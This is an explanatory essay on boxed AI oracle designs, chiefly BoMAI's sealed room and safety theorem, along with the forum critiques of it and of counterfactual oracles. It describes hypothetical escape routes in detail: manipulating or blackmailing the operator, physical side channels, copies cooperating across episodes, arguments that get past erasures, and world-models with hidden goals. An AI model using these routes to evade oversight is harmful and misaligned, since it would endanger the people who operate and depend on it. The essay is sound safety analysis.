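The BoMAI design lets its operator read long answers but keeps her locked in a room with the computer until the system has received its last reward of the episode. She may leave convinced of something false or dangerous, but by then nothing she does outside should increase the system's reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter wanted an "unambitious" reward maximiser, meaning one with no use for power in the outside world. Without such precautions, they expect a sufficiently capable system to seize control of its own reward and neutralise anyone who could interfere.

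Nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the whole world and a huge number of alternatives to decide what to print. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* presents the design as a solution in principle, with safety features that engineers might later add to practical systems.

### An episode in the sealed room

If the water company used BoMAI, an episode would go like this:

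1. The engineer joins the computer in the room and starts the episode. The only door locks.
2. The computer shows a text of limited length on a screen. She enters a reply, also of limited length, and a reward between 0 and 1. They repeat this for a fixed number of turns.
3. She can press a button to leave at any time. The computer then fills every remaining turn with an empty reply and a reward of 0, and only after that does the door open.
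4. If she stays too long, a time limit ends the episode.

The computer has no outside connection, and its operating system comes with a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification.

BoMAI learns from all its past episodes but tries to do well only in the current one. Before each episode it picks the world-model it considers most probable, where a world-model is a program that predicts which replies and rewards will follow any text. It then chooses its texts to maximise

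𝔼(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ)

where *r*₁ to *r*ₘ are the rewards for the *m* turns of this episode. If an episode has ten turns and the engineer usually gives 0.7, a text that makes her leave after the fourth turn costs BoMAI about 4.2 points.

This arrangement restricts what people can ask. The company could not reward a ninety-day forecast for its accuracy unless the engineer stayed in the room for ninety days. She has to reward whatever looks good to her at the time, so BoMAI has an incentive to be right only as far as she can recognise a right answer. In a worse case described by Wei Dai, she asks whether her symptoms need emergency treatment, and the true answer is yes. BoMAI does better by answering no, because a yes would make her leave the room.

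Dai raised this in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Michael Cohen's early 2019 forum post presenting a draft of the design. Cohen accepted that the operator had to be able to reward the task without leaving the room. He suggested sending in a cancer researcher to ask for a research proposal, which she would test outside before returning as a better judge of the next one. For some tasks a machine could set the reward, for instance by making a protein that BoMAI had described and measuring how it behaved. The sealed room would then need to contain a laboratory, and Cohen admitted that this example relied more on the box being secure.

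BoMAI also has to learn, and learning usually means trying things out. In some episodes a second person, the mentor, chooses the texts in its place. The chance of such an episode is

min(1, *η* · IG)

where IG is the amount BoMAI expects to learn about the world and about the mentor's behaviour, and *η* is a constant that the designers choose. There is only so much to learn, so the chance falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, provided that the true world and the mentor's true way of acting are among the possibilities it considers. They expect it to do far better than that, but do not prove it.

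Cohen used a human for exploration because he thought the more sophisticated methods he had considered were unsafe. An agent trying to learn everything, he reasoned, would have to try killing everyone in case that turned out to be a shortcut to high reward.

### What the closed door removes

Cohen and colleagues describe the setup with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first can directly affect the second. During an episode, arrows lead from BoMAI's text to the state of the room, which includes the engineer, and from the room to her reply and the reward. Arrows connect the room and the outside world only between episodes.

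BoMAI's text can therefore influence rewards in two ways. It can affect the reward the engineer sets in the same episode. It can also affect what she does after she leaves, and the resulting changes in the outside world may affect what happens in the room next time. But this second route affects only the rewards of later episodes, which BoMAI ignores.

If the engineer takes a phone into the room, BoMAI could persuade her to call a colleague, who could get the company's director to order her to give full marks. Events outside the room can then affect reward in the current episode, so influence over the director becomes useful to BoMAI even though its algorithm has not changed. The closed room removes the link from outside events to current reward, and a leak could restore it.

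The episodic reward matters as much as the sealed room. If BoMAI were designed to maximize rewards from later episodes too, it would have an incentive to use the longer path even if the room were perfectly sealed.

Chalmers had worried that information leaking into a simulated world would help an AI escape from it. Cohen and colleagues expect an advanced system to infer that the outside world exists, and their argument does not depend on keeping it ignorant. Even if the system knew exactly how to take over the outside world, it would gain nothing by doing so.

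### Why a true diagram is not enough

BoMAI acts on its world-model's predictions, so the diagram helps only if the world-model matches it. Cohen and colleagues point out a way it might not.

When the engineer enters 0.7, the computer stores the number in a memory cell. One world-model might predict the number she enters, and another the number in the cell. These are the same as long as nobody has tampered with the memory, so both models fit BoMAI's experience equally well. But under the second model, a text could still earn the maximum reward after the door had opened, if it tricked the engineer into starting some process outside that ended with somebody changing the cell to 1. BoMAI would then have a reason to influence the outside world, even though the room was sealed and the diagram was correct.

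More experience may not show which model is right, because the models' predictions differ only on what would follow from tampering that has never happened. Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI favour the entered-number model from the start.

Each world-model is a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, and it has two kinds of working memory. During an episode it can use only a strip of ℓ cells. Between episodes it can use unlimited memory but cannot output any rewards. The weight BoMAI gives a model at the outset is proportional to

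βˡ, with the exponent *l* = ℓ and 0 < β < 1

If β is 0.001, every extra cell makes a model a thousand times less probable.

The entered-number model can treat the outside world as frozen while the door is shut and update it between episodes. The stored-number model can't do this, because it must output its rewards during the episode and they depend on what the engineer will do later. It therefore has to work out part of the outside world's future on the short strip, which Cohen and colleagues expect to take more memory.

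If the stored-number model needs three extra cells and β is 0.001, the penalty makes it a billion times less probable at the start. Even if it is a simpler program in other respects and gains a factor of a million from that, it still starts out a thousand times less probable, and it never catches up if the two models keep predicting equally well. A model that predicts the engineer's replies better can overcome the penalty, because its advantage grows with every episode, so the penalty doesn't prevent BoMAI from learning.

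The draft had used different mechanisms, including a penalty on computing time and an "amnesia antechamber" to erase the operator's memory. Joe Collman objected in the comments that predicting the engineer might require BoMAI to understand her mind, and that simulating her life outside could help with that. A harmless model might then perform much of the same computation as a dangerous one. Cohen replied that his argument required only some of that computation to be wasted, but said he had been unable to derive this from a simpler principle. Collman doubted that it was true in general and suggested more specific assumptions, for instance about physics. The 2020 conference version dropped the antechamber and penalised memory instead of time, but it raises a similar question, because a model that already has to store a lot about the engineer's life may need little extra memory to predict what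 she will do when she gets home.

### What the theorem promises

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts correspond to something in the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. By this definition, the entered-number model is benign but the stored-number model is not.

The Space Requirements Assumption is that any model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model of the true environment. A model counts as accurate enough only if its probabilities for everything that could happen from then on, under BoMAI's actual behaviour, differ from the true ones by at most some small number ε.

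From this they prove the Eventual Benignity theorem:

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, every world-model BoMAI uses is benign) = 1

The proof is short:

1. With enough experience, BoMAI's chosen model becomes accurate enough for the assumption to apply.
2. If β is small enough, the chosen model very probably ends up using no more memory than the true one.
3. By the assumption, an accurate model that is not benign would use more memory than that. BoMAI therefore very probably stops choosing such models.

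Most of the weight rests on the assumption, since the third step is only a matter of putting it together with the other two.

Cohen and colleagues describe the result as "probably asymptotically unambitious". They include "probably" because, for any particular β, BoMAI might never settle permanently on benign models. A smaller β makes this less likely, but the theorem does not give a value that is small enough.

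"Asymptotically" means that the guarantee applies only after some unknown number of episodes. It would hold even if BoMAI were dangerous in each of the first million. That would be tolerable for a chess program, which can lose a million games while learning to play well, but a system capable of causing a catastrophe might cause one in a single bad episode.

Paul Christiano showed how long the wait could be under the draft's penalty on computing time. He supposed that a faithful simulation of the room took 10¹⁵ steps and that each step multiplied a model's weight by 0.999. The simulation would then start with a weight of about *e* to the power of minus a trillion. But a model could avoid most of this penalty by looking up its predictions in a table, because the draft did not count the time needed to prepare the table. Christiano calculated that the penalty would begin to work as intended only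 after a number of episodes comparable to a busy beaver number for a trillion, which is vastly larger than anything physically possible. Cohen conceded the point, paid Christiano $90 and changed the penalty.

The largest prize, $120, went to Wei Dai, who worried that intelligent beings might evolve inside a simulated universe, which a short program can produce. They could predict the engineer's behaviour accurately until BoMAI relied on their model, then use it to take control. Cohen thought this unlikely, because a program that made the predictions directly would be faster than one that simulated beings to make them. Christiano noted that the beings' model would lose credibility each time it misbehaved, so they could cause trouble only a finite number of times, though even this might be enough to harm people without violating the theorem.

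For the early period, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. BoMAI can learn very quickly from the mentor's episodes that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, but that lesson alone would not rule out the stored-number model, which also predicts zero reward for the turns after the door opens, as long as nobody has touched the memory.

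Setting a very severe penalty as a precaution also delays the point at which BoMAI accepts a model detailed enough to be useful. For the earlier penalty, Cohen advised starting with a severe one and relaxing it gradually. Dai asked how anyone would know when to stop, since relaxing it too far could be dangerous and trial and error would not be safe. The memory penalty raises the same difficulty.

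### Do larger worlds need more memory?

The Space Requirements Assumption is partly an empirical claim about models, so Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence. They used the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard reinforcement learning tasks, as of 3 September 2019. For each task, they picked the agent with the smallest neural network among those that scored above the median. They measured the task's size by how many numbers describe its state, and the network's memory by the width of its widest hidden layer.

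Ten tasks qualified, and larger ones generally needed wider networks. Balancing a pendulum, a task with a three-number state, needed a width of only 8. Two walking tasks with 24-number states needed widths of 400 and 1,600. Across the ten tasks, the rank correlation between task size and network width is about 0.9.

The trend is clear, but it is only loosely related to the assumption. Those two walking tasks have states of the same size, yet their networks differ fourfold in width, so something besides state size affects the width. Leaderboard entrants were trying to score well and may have had little reason to find the smallest network that works. Many agents of this kind also learn how to act without building a model of the world, whereas the assumption is about models.

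A better test would compare a task with a larger task that contains it, as the outside world contains the room. Cohen and colleagues name this as the next step and report finding no data on it. They present their figures mostly to show that the assumption is testable, and say the figures do not settle it.

### Building the room

The draft stated that no information could leave while the door was closed. Collman commented that Cohen should present this as a requirement of the setup, not an assumption. Whoever builds the room has to find and block every other way out, and suppose that the AI has already won over the operator.

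The distinction matters because an assumption is easy to write down. Cohen replied that he had left out the physical details because they were "not really a topic in computer science", and then sketched a room. A fuller version of the sketch became an appendix to the paper.

The operator sits in a glass box. Around it are a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage. Each layer has an airtight door. The computer is in the inner wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen through the glass but cannot take the machine apart. She types by blocking laser beams with her hands. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation, with her inside. Cohen and colleagues consider her job much safer than a coal miner's or an astronaut's. To leave, she blocks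 a particular beam, which ends the episode, disarms the explosives, lets air into the vacuums and unlocks the doors.

The Oxford group's box of 2012 was similar, but its gatekeeper stood outside. BoMAI's room confines the person as well, so its designers had to consider everything that a human body can emit. They make three assumptions about physics:

- Information travels only by waves in matter, by pieces of matter, by light or by gravitational waves.
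- The operator cannot start a nuclear reaction with her body and clothes.
- She cannot control any particles she emits that pass through glass.

The hardest problem is the solid support holding up the glass box, because vibrations can travel along it. Cohen and colleagues argue that the builders need to block only a limited range of frequencies. The operator's limited energy rules out very high frequencies, and very low ones cannot carry much information before the episode ends. One part of the support would damp the vibrations, and another would add enough random noise to mask what remained. They suggest noise cancellation for the damping but do not work out the engineering.

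The paper also discusses some very unlikely ways a signal could leave the room. A person blocks slightly more neutrinos than air does, so she could in theory signal by moving around, but she stops only about one every few years. Muons, another kind of particle that passes through walls, could be blocked with lead. Gravitational waves from her movements would be far too weak to detect.

The appendix claims only that builders could keep the operator from sending out more than some chosen number of bits during an episode. The causal diagram has no arrow for even a small leak, so the room only approximates what the proof uses. A few bits hidden in noise may well be harmless, especially if nobody is listening, but showing this would take a further argument. Schroeder de Witt's point about the damage that one well-chosen bit can do also applies here.

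### Can anyone prove that a room is sealed?

One critic in the thread thought the room was thoroughly engineered but still would not trust it with a superintelligence, because an unknown channel might move matter or feed into some other channel even if no human was listening. The critic also listed equipment that Cohen had not mentioned, including the power supply, cooling, air supply, and input and output devices. Any of these could carry a signal if it connected to the outside, as the electricity meter did in the water company's basement.

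Cohen had fairly good answers about the equipment. The computer and its power supply would sit in the inner concrete wall, behind the second vacuum and the Faraday cage. Capping the power would limit how much noise the builders needed to add. The room would have no cooling system except perhaps some ice on the floor, and the operator could bring an oxygen tank. Another commenter suggested encrypting the AI as well, much as Christiano had proposed in 2010.

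Cohen and the critic disagreed more deeply about unknown physics. Cohen said he was happy to depend on a proof that something was physically impossible, and did not regard this as trying to outsmart the AI. The critic replied that such a proof shows only that something is impossible under a particular model of physics, and that a superintelligence would probably understand physics better than people do. Cohen accepted this and said instead that, given limits on the energy and power available in the room, he thought it extremely likely that no other way of sending information existed. He also withdrew an earlier suggestion that unknown signals were harmless because nobody outside would know how to detect them.

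Cohen's method improves on a list of known leaks. A limit on energy covers every signal that uses a given carrier, including signals nobody has thought of, so the builders need only a complete list of carriers, which is much shorter and rests on well-tested physics. But the proof cannot supply that list or guarantee that a contractor sealed the doors properly. The critic, who also thought that a box was always either unnecessary or sufficient, was right that these doubts would remain.

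The theorem also relies on a physical premise, that nobody has tampered with the computer. Cohen and colleagues observe that all results in computer science assume this. Unlike most programs, however, the AI in this design might have an incentive to arrange the tampering.

### The gatekeeper inside the box

BoMAI's operator can open the door at any time without asking anyone. This would be a serious weakness in most boxes, but BoMAI gains nothing by persuading her to open it early and loses the rest of the episode's rewards if she does. In Yudkowsky's role-plays, the person playing the AI won by getting out, whereas BoMAI would do better to keep the operator in the room and persuade her to type in a reward of 1.

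BoMAI may well manipulate the operator into giving it a high reward. Dai thought there was a more than 90% chance that the best strategy would be hypnosis or something similar, if the episodes and answers were long enough. He worried less about hypnosis than about the AI giving the operator a world view that made her feel she should be generous to it. The persuasion experiments of 2026 make such manipulation easier to believe. Its effects fade, but that would hardly help, because they only have to last until the operator enters the reward.

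Cohen considered this a failure but not a dangerous one. BoMAI has no incentive to influence what a manipulated operator does afterwards, so it would not teach her how to take over the world. If she left the room with a bad answer, people could change the setup and try again. He suggested having a second person watch for signs of manipulation from a separate part of the room, with no power except to end the episode.

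Dai answered that harm does not have to be intended. An idea that makes one operator generous might also make her want to spread it, and a sufficiently persuasive bad idea could do lasting damage to humanity. He also thought that repeated repairs could increase the risk. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely ways to manipulate the operator, and one of them is catastrophic. People who give up after the first manipulation run a 1% risk of catastrophe, but the risk rises to 20% if they block each method they discover and keep going until they have seen twenty.

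Another commenter argued that the design was safe because the operator was easy to manipulate. As long as BoMAI can get the maximum reward by manipulating her, it has no need to try anything harder. If the company picks a very stubborn engineer and adds a guard to watch her, some obscure physical trick may become the easiest way to get the reward. Cohen disagreed. He said the design was safe because BoMAI has no goal outside the room, which is true "if and only if the box is secure". In his view, making the operator harder to manipulate is safe, but only because the box is secure.

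Cohen and colleagues regard blackmail as the most serious concern about the operator. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless she gave it a high reward. Since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the threat after she gave it the reward. They reply that it could carry out the threat only through her, so she could prevent the damage by doing nothing when she left. That works if she knows which of her actions would cause the damage, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that she might unknowingly act as BoMAI's agent. An operator who never acted on anything she had read would avoid this risk, but she would have no reason to enter the room.

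The engineer can still leave the room with a convincing plan and open the sluices. By then BoMAI's reward is final, so if the room was sealed and BoMAI believed it was, BoMAI wrote the plan to impress her, not to flood the town. The plan could still flood the town, and she has to check that herself.

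## Does an oracle with no motive to escape still need a secure box?

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter argue that BoMAI has nothing to gain by escaping. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* they give the reasoning in four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses its texts only to maximise the current episode's reward.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, which ends the episode.
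3. By then it has received all of the episode's rewards.
4. Affecting the outside world therefore does nothing for the reward it is maximising.

The BoMAI paper presents its design as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis, which it credits to Steve Omohundro. The thesis is that an agent with a goal will probably seek power, because power makes almost any goal easier to reach. BoMAI might still seek power over the operator, but power outside the room would come too late to help it reach its goal.

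The counterfactual oracle has a similar defence, since it gets no reward for answers that people read. The low-bandwidth oracle lacks this defence, and its operators rely on the permitted answers not including a dangerous message.

An oracle with no motive to escape may also have no motive to stay in its box. BoMAI's formula, for example, breaks ties arbitrarily. If two texts have the same expected reward and one of them will lead the engineer to flood the town next week, the formula gives BoMAI no reason to choose the other.

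### The dilemma

In 2019, a critic commenting on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* argued that a design like BoMAI, the one the paper proposes, never needs both a safe AI and a secure box. The box need not be secure if the AI doesn't want to get out, and the AI need not be safe if it can't get out. The critic added that an AI that needed to be confined wouldn't be very useful. BoMAI seemed to the critic to be an AI that wouldn't want to get out, as long as hacking the operator was easier than getting out of the room.

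BoMAI's lack of a motive to escape depends on the box, so it doesn't justify removing it. This undermines the first half of the dilemma, since step 2 of the argument is true only while the room is sealed. If the builders decided that BoMAI had no wish to leave and therefore spent less on the vacuum and the concrete, they could give it a reason to leave.

The safety theorem also depends on the room being secure. It assumes that any accurate world-model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one. But if a leak in the room lets outside events change the current reward, the true model is not benign. The assumption would then require the true model to need more memory than itself, which is impossible.

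The two safeguards give less protection together than they would if they were independent, because a usable leak in the room also gives BoMAI a motive to escape. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a usable leak and a separate one-in-ten chance that the system has some goal outside the room. If an escape required both, the risk would be at most one in a hundred. Since the leak is enough by itself, the risk is closer to one in ten.

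A leak is useful to BoMAI only if it lets BoMAI's influence out of the room and lets the effects back in before the episode ends. A fan that hums in Morse code only lets influence out. The counterfactual oracle needs only an outward leak, because its validator measures the outside world. If it could open the sluices through a side channel, it could make its hidden forecast come true without receiving any signal in return. The no-motive argument is therefore more robust for BoMAI than for the counterfactual oracle.

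The second half of the dilemma fails for a different reason. Even a perfectly sealed oracle gives answers that people act on, so if it has a goal in the outside world, it could pursue that goal by giving bad advice. The critic partly concedes this in the remark about usefulness, since a box makes the AI's goals irrelevant only if nobody uses its answers.

### Is it enough if the operator is the easier target?

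The critic concluded that the box doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it is harder to beat than the operator. The argument is partly right, because a system that can already get the maximum reward by talking gains nothing more by escaping. But the reward each route brings matters more than its difficulty.

BoMAI can earn at most 10 in an episode of ten turns. If it can persuade the engineer to give 0.95 each time, it earns 9.5. Suppose a physical escape would bring the full 10 if it worked and nothing if it failed. It would then be worth trying only if its chance of success were better than 95%. With a strict engineer who gives only 0.6 each time, the chance would need to be only more than 60%. If a failed attempt goes unnoticed and the conversation continues, BoMAI loses nothing by trying, so any chance of success is enough with either engineer. The critic's argument works well only if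 the company hires a gullible engineer, who would be a poor judge of the answers.

The argument also doesn't apply to the counterfactual oracle. Nobody reads the answers that determine its reward, so it has no operator to persuade.

### Is it enough if the AI believes in the box?

Another commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* liked the distinction between an AI that can't influence the outside world and one that believes it can't, and wondered whether the belief alone would bring some of the benefits. Cohen and colleagues agree that the belief is necessary, because BoMAI acts on its world-model.

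BoMAI could falsely believe for some time that its room is sealed. Its model becomes accurate about what follows from the texts it actually produces, but BoMAI may never test its predictions about other texts. If nothing has ever come through a hole in the wall, BoMAI's experience is the same as in a sealed room, and its penalty on memory favours the model without the hole. But one accidental signal that raised the reward would count as evidence against the belief, and the designers would be relying on a very capable learner not to notice it.

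In *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box*, SilentCal (2018) proposed an oracle that would be certain, regardless of evidence, that its actions affect neither the world it observes nor its own internal state. It would still write correct answers, because its goal is to have correct answers in its output, whatever happens to them afterwards.

The idea uses a known defect of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learner, as a safety feature. AIXI cannot represent itself as a physical object, so it cannot conclude that dropping an anvil on its own hardware would stop it working. This is a serious problem for a robot, but SilentCal thought it would matter much less for an oracle, which has little opportunity to damage its own hardware.

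In SilentCal's example, an oracle needs a calculation too long for its own hardware. It accidentally creates a worldwide network of hijacked computers, which sends it the result. The oracle can't conclude that it caused this, so it probably decides that a second AI just like it exists somewhere in the physical world. It could even work out how that AI might break out of its box, but it would consider the same steps futile for itself.

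The weak point is the imaginary twin. The oracle might expect the twin to reason the same way it does, decide to act as the twin should, and so break out. SilentCal thought this unlikely, because each would prefer to leave the effort to the other. The post describes itself as "Likely wrong, but I don't know how". In the comments, SilentCal noted that the certainty would be impossible to build into a system that tries things at random and repeats whatever works, and that even a suitable oracle might build a helper program of that kind. The design also does nothing to make the answers safe, so it would need something like a counterfactual reward as well.

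When a reader asked how the proposal differed from the counterfactual oracle, SilentCal replied that the older design doesn't address side channels, because it doesn't constrain how the oracle arrives at its answer. This suggests a motive for escape other than cheating. The water company's forecaster would do better with live readings from the gauges upstream. If they cut its typical error from 5 percentage points to 3, the variance would fall from 25 to 9, and with one erasure in a hundred the oracle would gain 0.16 points on average. Even an honest forecaster therefore has a reason to get onto the internet, and only a better box removes the opportunity.

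### Dangerous messages found by chance

The no-motive argument covers what an oracle does on purpose, but a system that is still learning also does things by accident. One critic of the counterfactual oracle worried in 2019 that it would spend a long time trying out answers early on because it is rewarded so rarely. It might stumble on a message that persuades people to release it or contains the code for a successor. Shutting the oracle down after it answers would not help, since people would still read the message.

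A defender replied that nothing pushes the oracle towards such messages, so the chance of hitting one at random is infinitesimal. This is clearly right for an oracle that types random characters. There are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space, so even if 10¹⁰⁰ of them would open the box, a random string would do so only about once in 10⁴³ tries. But nobody would build such an oracle. A system that had learned to write fluent advice would explore plausible sentences, and nobody knows what proportion of those are dangerous.

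The critic also thought that the design could mislead a learner by automatically giving a zero to any answer that people read. With squared-error scoring, every score after an erasure is zero or negative, so that automatic zero is the best possible result. A learner with few records might have one honest forecast that scored −25 after an erasure and one manipulative text that scored 0 because nobody erased it, and wrongly learn to favor manipulative texts. The critic accepted a simple fix, which is to skip the learning step whenever there is no erasure. Training the oracle before anyone uses it would also shorten the period of trial and error.

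A more secure box can't stop a dangerous message that the oracle prints as its permitted output. A narrower output channel helps, provided the keepers have set the limit correctly. If they allow a million short messages and have overlooked a dangerous one, an oracle choosing at random has a one-in-a-million chance of printing it each time, which is far higher than its chance of printing a long dangerous message by accident.

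BoMAI avoids random trials by letting a human mentor explore. Its accidents would come from texts it chose for their effect on the operator. Cohen's general answer in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* was that surprising things happen mostly under optimisation pressure. He still thought people would be right to check for catastrophic side effects, as they were right to ask whether the first nuclear reaction would ignite the atmosphere. His answer is less reassuring for BoMAI than for a forecaster, because BoMAI optimises for persuading someone, and Dai worried that a persuasive idea might spread.

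### Oracles that cooperate with their copies

Armstrong's *Contest* specifies that the oracles in both 2017 designs care only about the current episode. Shutting the oracle down after each answer doesn't guarantee this. One critic pointed out that an intelligent oracle would know an almost identical version of itself would soon face a similar question, and that if it wanted that version to succeed, it would still want to escape. Others replied that the designers choose the oracle's goal and can leave future versions out of it.

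Even an oracle that cares only about its own episode might cooperate with its copies. For example, suppose each oracle in a series of identical ones gets a reward of 0.6 for an honest answer. Each could instead accept 0.1 less to steer the company towards an easier question next time, which would raise the next oracle's reward by 0.3.

Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an action by what it causes, so an episodic oracle keeps its 0.1 because the benefit of giving it up would go to a later copy. Under functional or updateless decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were deciding what every copy of its reasoning will do. If all the copies help, each one after the first gives up 0.1 but gains 0.3, and so earns 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.8. Such an oracle could therefore join a long-running plan purely out of self-interest. Defenders of the episodic designs accepted that these designs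 seem to need causal decision theory or something close to it.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who entered the contest, tried to remove the benefit by changing the scoring. His proposal would subtract the average error of the other answers in the group from each answer's error. With errors of 2, 4 and 6, the adjusted scores are −3, 0 and 3. If the copies make all the questions easier and cut their errors to 1, 3 and 5, the adjusted scores stay the same, so the copies gain nothing.

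Hubinger then pointed out why this might not work in practice. The subtracted amount doesn't depend on the answer being scored, so subtracting it doesn't change how the score varies with the answer. Gradient descent trains a system using only that variation, so the old and new scoring would train exactly the same oracle. He took this as a sign that gradient descent can't distinguish a system with a single-episode goal from one whose goal also covers other episodes.

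A better box would help a little, since wiping the computer between episodes would stop copies from leaving each other notes, but it couldn't stop them from cooperating through their answers. Restricting answers to a short list limits what each copy can contribute, though the copies could still combine several answers. BoMAI, as designed by Cohen and colleagues, evaluates its texts by their predicted effect on the current episode's reward, so it has no reason to cooperate with later episodes. A practical version would keep that protection only if training preserved it.

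### Oracles that learn from one another

Two counterfactual oracles can spoil each other's forecasts even if both are entirely honest, both boxes are perfect, and neither oracle knows that the other exists, as in the example of the two investment firms. If each starts by predicting a profit of 6 and keeps adopting the average profit it observes after its own erasures, the forecasts rise to about 7.8, then 8.8 and 9.5, and settle at 10.4.

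A shared random device would prevent this drift, but Christiano questioned whether it was worth preventing. Ordinary machine learning systems already train on data from a world full of other such systems, and he asked in *Contest* why it was bad if they converged. He wanted to avoid powerful optimisation working against people, and he didn't count this as an example. That is a fair point about escape, but people adopted the counterfactual oracle to learn what would happen if nobody read a forecast, and 10.4 is a badly wrong answer to that question.

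Hubinger's contest entry shows that a single oracle can run into a similar problem. After an erasure, a person would answer the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and an automated system would compare that answer with the oracle's own, which stays hidden. But the person reads the oracle's answers to the smaller questions. Another contestant noticed that the oracle could exploit this by answering every question with a convincing argument for repeating that same argument. A person who was convinced would write it down, and it would match the hidden answer. The oracle's message would then get past the erasure without any leak in the box. A narrow channel would help, since the argument has to be long enough to convince someone.

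### Messages from a hostile future AI

An oracle can also deliver a dangerous message that somebody else wrote. One contest entry proposed asking the counterfactual oracle to predict the best posts that would appear on an AI safety forum if nobody saw its answer. Chris Leong, a commenter, asked what would happen if another AI wrote some of those posts to manipulate people. Because the oracle is designed to predict posts accurately, it would print those too.

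Another entry shows the problem more clearly. Its oracle predicts the message that its keepers would write to their past selves if its answer were erased. The keepers promise that in that case they will spend a week observing the world and then make the message as useful as they can. The entrant soon noticed that a hostile AI could take over during that week and write the message instead.

The danger grows if people relay messages from further ahead. Before writing this week's message, the keepers might ask the oracle for next week's, which could draw on the message from the week after that. If a hostile AI has a 0.01% chance of arising each week, a single forecast has the same chance of containing its message. The chance rises to about 0.5% for a chain that reaches a year ahead, and about 5% for one that reaches ten years ahead.

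The contestant first concluded that people shouldn't use oracles with long answers at all. Others thought this too categorical, and the discussion produced several partial answers:

- The keepers could ask about a more secure source, such as a research team's private forum.
- After an erasure, they could stop using oracles until the period of the forecast is over. This breaks the chain, and because erasures are rare, insurance could cover the cost. The contestant called it a big improvement, though a hostile AI could still send a message back one step.
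- The hostile AI might not bother. The people around it never saw the oracle's answer, so its message only has an effect in a world where the random device came out differently. It would have to pay a cost in its own world for the sake of one that didn't happen. (Philosophers of decision theory call a similar choice counterfactual mugging.)

It would be unwise to rely on the last answer, because it depends on how an unknown AI makes decisions. A more secure box for the oracle doesn't help, because the hostile AI is outside it. A narrower channel does help, because an AI that controlled the reservoir could choose the water level that the forecaster predicts but couldn't fit much persuasion into one number. BoMAI is less exposed, since the operator settles its reward before any future AI can interfere. However, she could recreate the problem by rewarding predictions of future texts.

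### A system that learned a different goal

All these arguments assume that the oracle pursues the reward its designers chose. Christiano objected to this way of reasoning in the contest thread. His example was the claim that a model won't take manipulative actions because they don't help it get a high reward, which is essentially the no-motive argument. He instead wanted an argument that a model with the right property exists and that training will find it.

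Training selects a system for what it does, and many goals can produce the same behaviour. Hubinger described two oracles, one that cares only about its own reward and one that cares equally about its copies' rewards. Tests on the training questions would hardly distinguish them. He expected most trained systems with goals of their own to care about more than the rare occasions when their answers are erased. A reward of zero on the other occasions may not deter such a system from printing a message that gets it released.

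BoMAI doesn't train a system this way, but its world-model could cause a similar problem. A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* described a world-model with a hidden goal. Suppose the mentor's best text earns 0.7, while BoMAI could choose texts that would earn 0.95, 0.9 or 0.8, and the 0.8 text serves the model's goal. The model correctly predicts 0.8 for that text but falsely predicts zero for the other two. BoMAI chooses the 0.8 text and never tries the others, so it never discovers that those predictions were false. It still does better than the mentor, as its theorem requires.

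Cohen answered that if the model favours a text for its effects outside the room, the rewards it predicts depend on outside events, so his assumptions rule the model out. If it favours the text for some other reason, it is harmless by his definition. This works if the assumptions are true, but it depends on the claim that such a model would need extra computation. The commenter had suggested that it might need less, because it doesn't have to work out what the rejected texts would really earn. Cohen also acknowledged that anyone who replaced BoMAI's impossible calculations with practical approximations would have to check whether these allowed hidden goals of this kind.

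In Christiano's related work, as Wei Dai understood it, overseers would look inside a model during training and penalise any goal it wasn't supposed to have. Dai wasn't sure how this could work when the overseers weren't very smart. Until somebody has a reliable method for this, the keepers can't know that their oracle has no wish to escape. A secure box and a narrow channel both limit what it can do if it does want to escape.

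The table lists the assumption that each failure breaks in each design, and what would help.

| Failure | Counterfactual oracle | Low-bandwidth oracle | BoMAI | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A side channel reaches the reward or useful information | No side channels | No side channels | The room is sealed | Better box |
| The system finds a harmful message by chance | Unrewarded messages don't appear | Every permitted answer is safe | A text chosen to please the operator does no harm outside | Narrower channel |
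| Copies cooperate across episodes | Only this episode matters | Only this episode matters | Holds as written; a trained version might break it | Narrower channel, and wiping the computer between episodes |
| Several oracles learn from one another | An erasure hides every forecast that could affect the result | None; its answers can already be self-confirming | None, if the operator judges the answer in the room | Neither; a shared random device |
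| A hostile future AI shapes the answer | The predicted text has a trustworthy author | Whoever gives the reward later is trustworthy | None, unless the operator rewards predictions of future text | Narrower channel and shorter forecasts |
| The system has a goal other than its reward | The system pursues its reward | The system pursues its reward | The world-model has no goal of its own | Both, as a limit on the damage |

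## Was it reasonable to assume a secure box?

Many of the dangers that remain when an oracle has no motive to escape require a better box, and none of the designs of 2017 to 2019 fully provides one. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed a perfect box. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter proved their theorem for a sealed room and sketched the room in an appendix. Researchers routinely make assumptions, and whether this one was reasonable depends on whether it made some other problem easier to solve and whether anyone was working on the part it left out.

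### What a conditional result is good for

Suppose an oracle has a 5% chance of escaping through a side channel and an independent 20% chance of escaping through its answers. The total risk is then 24%. A design that makes the answers harmless cuts it to 5%, even if the designers know nothing about how to secure the box.

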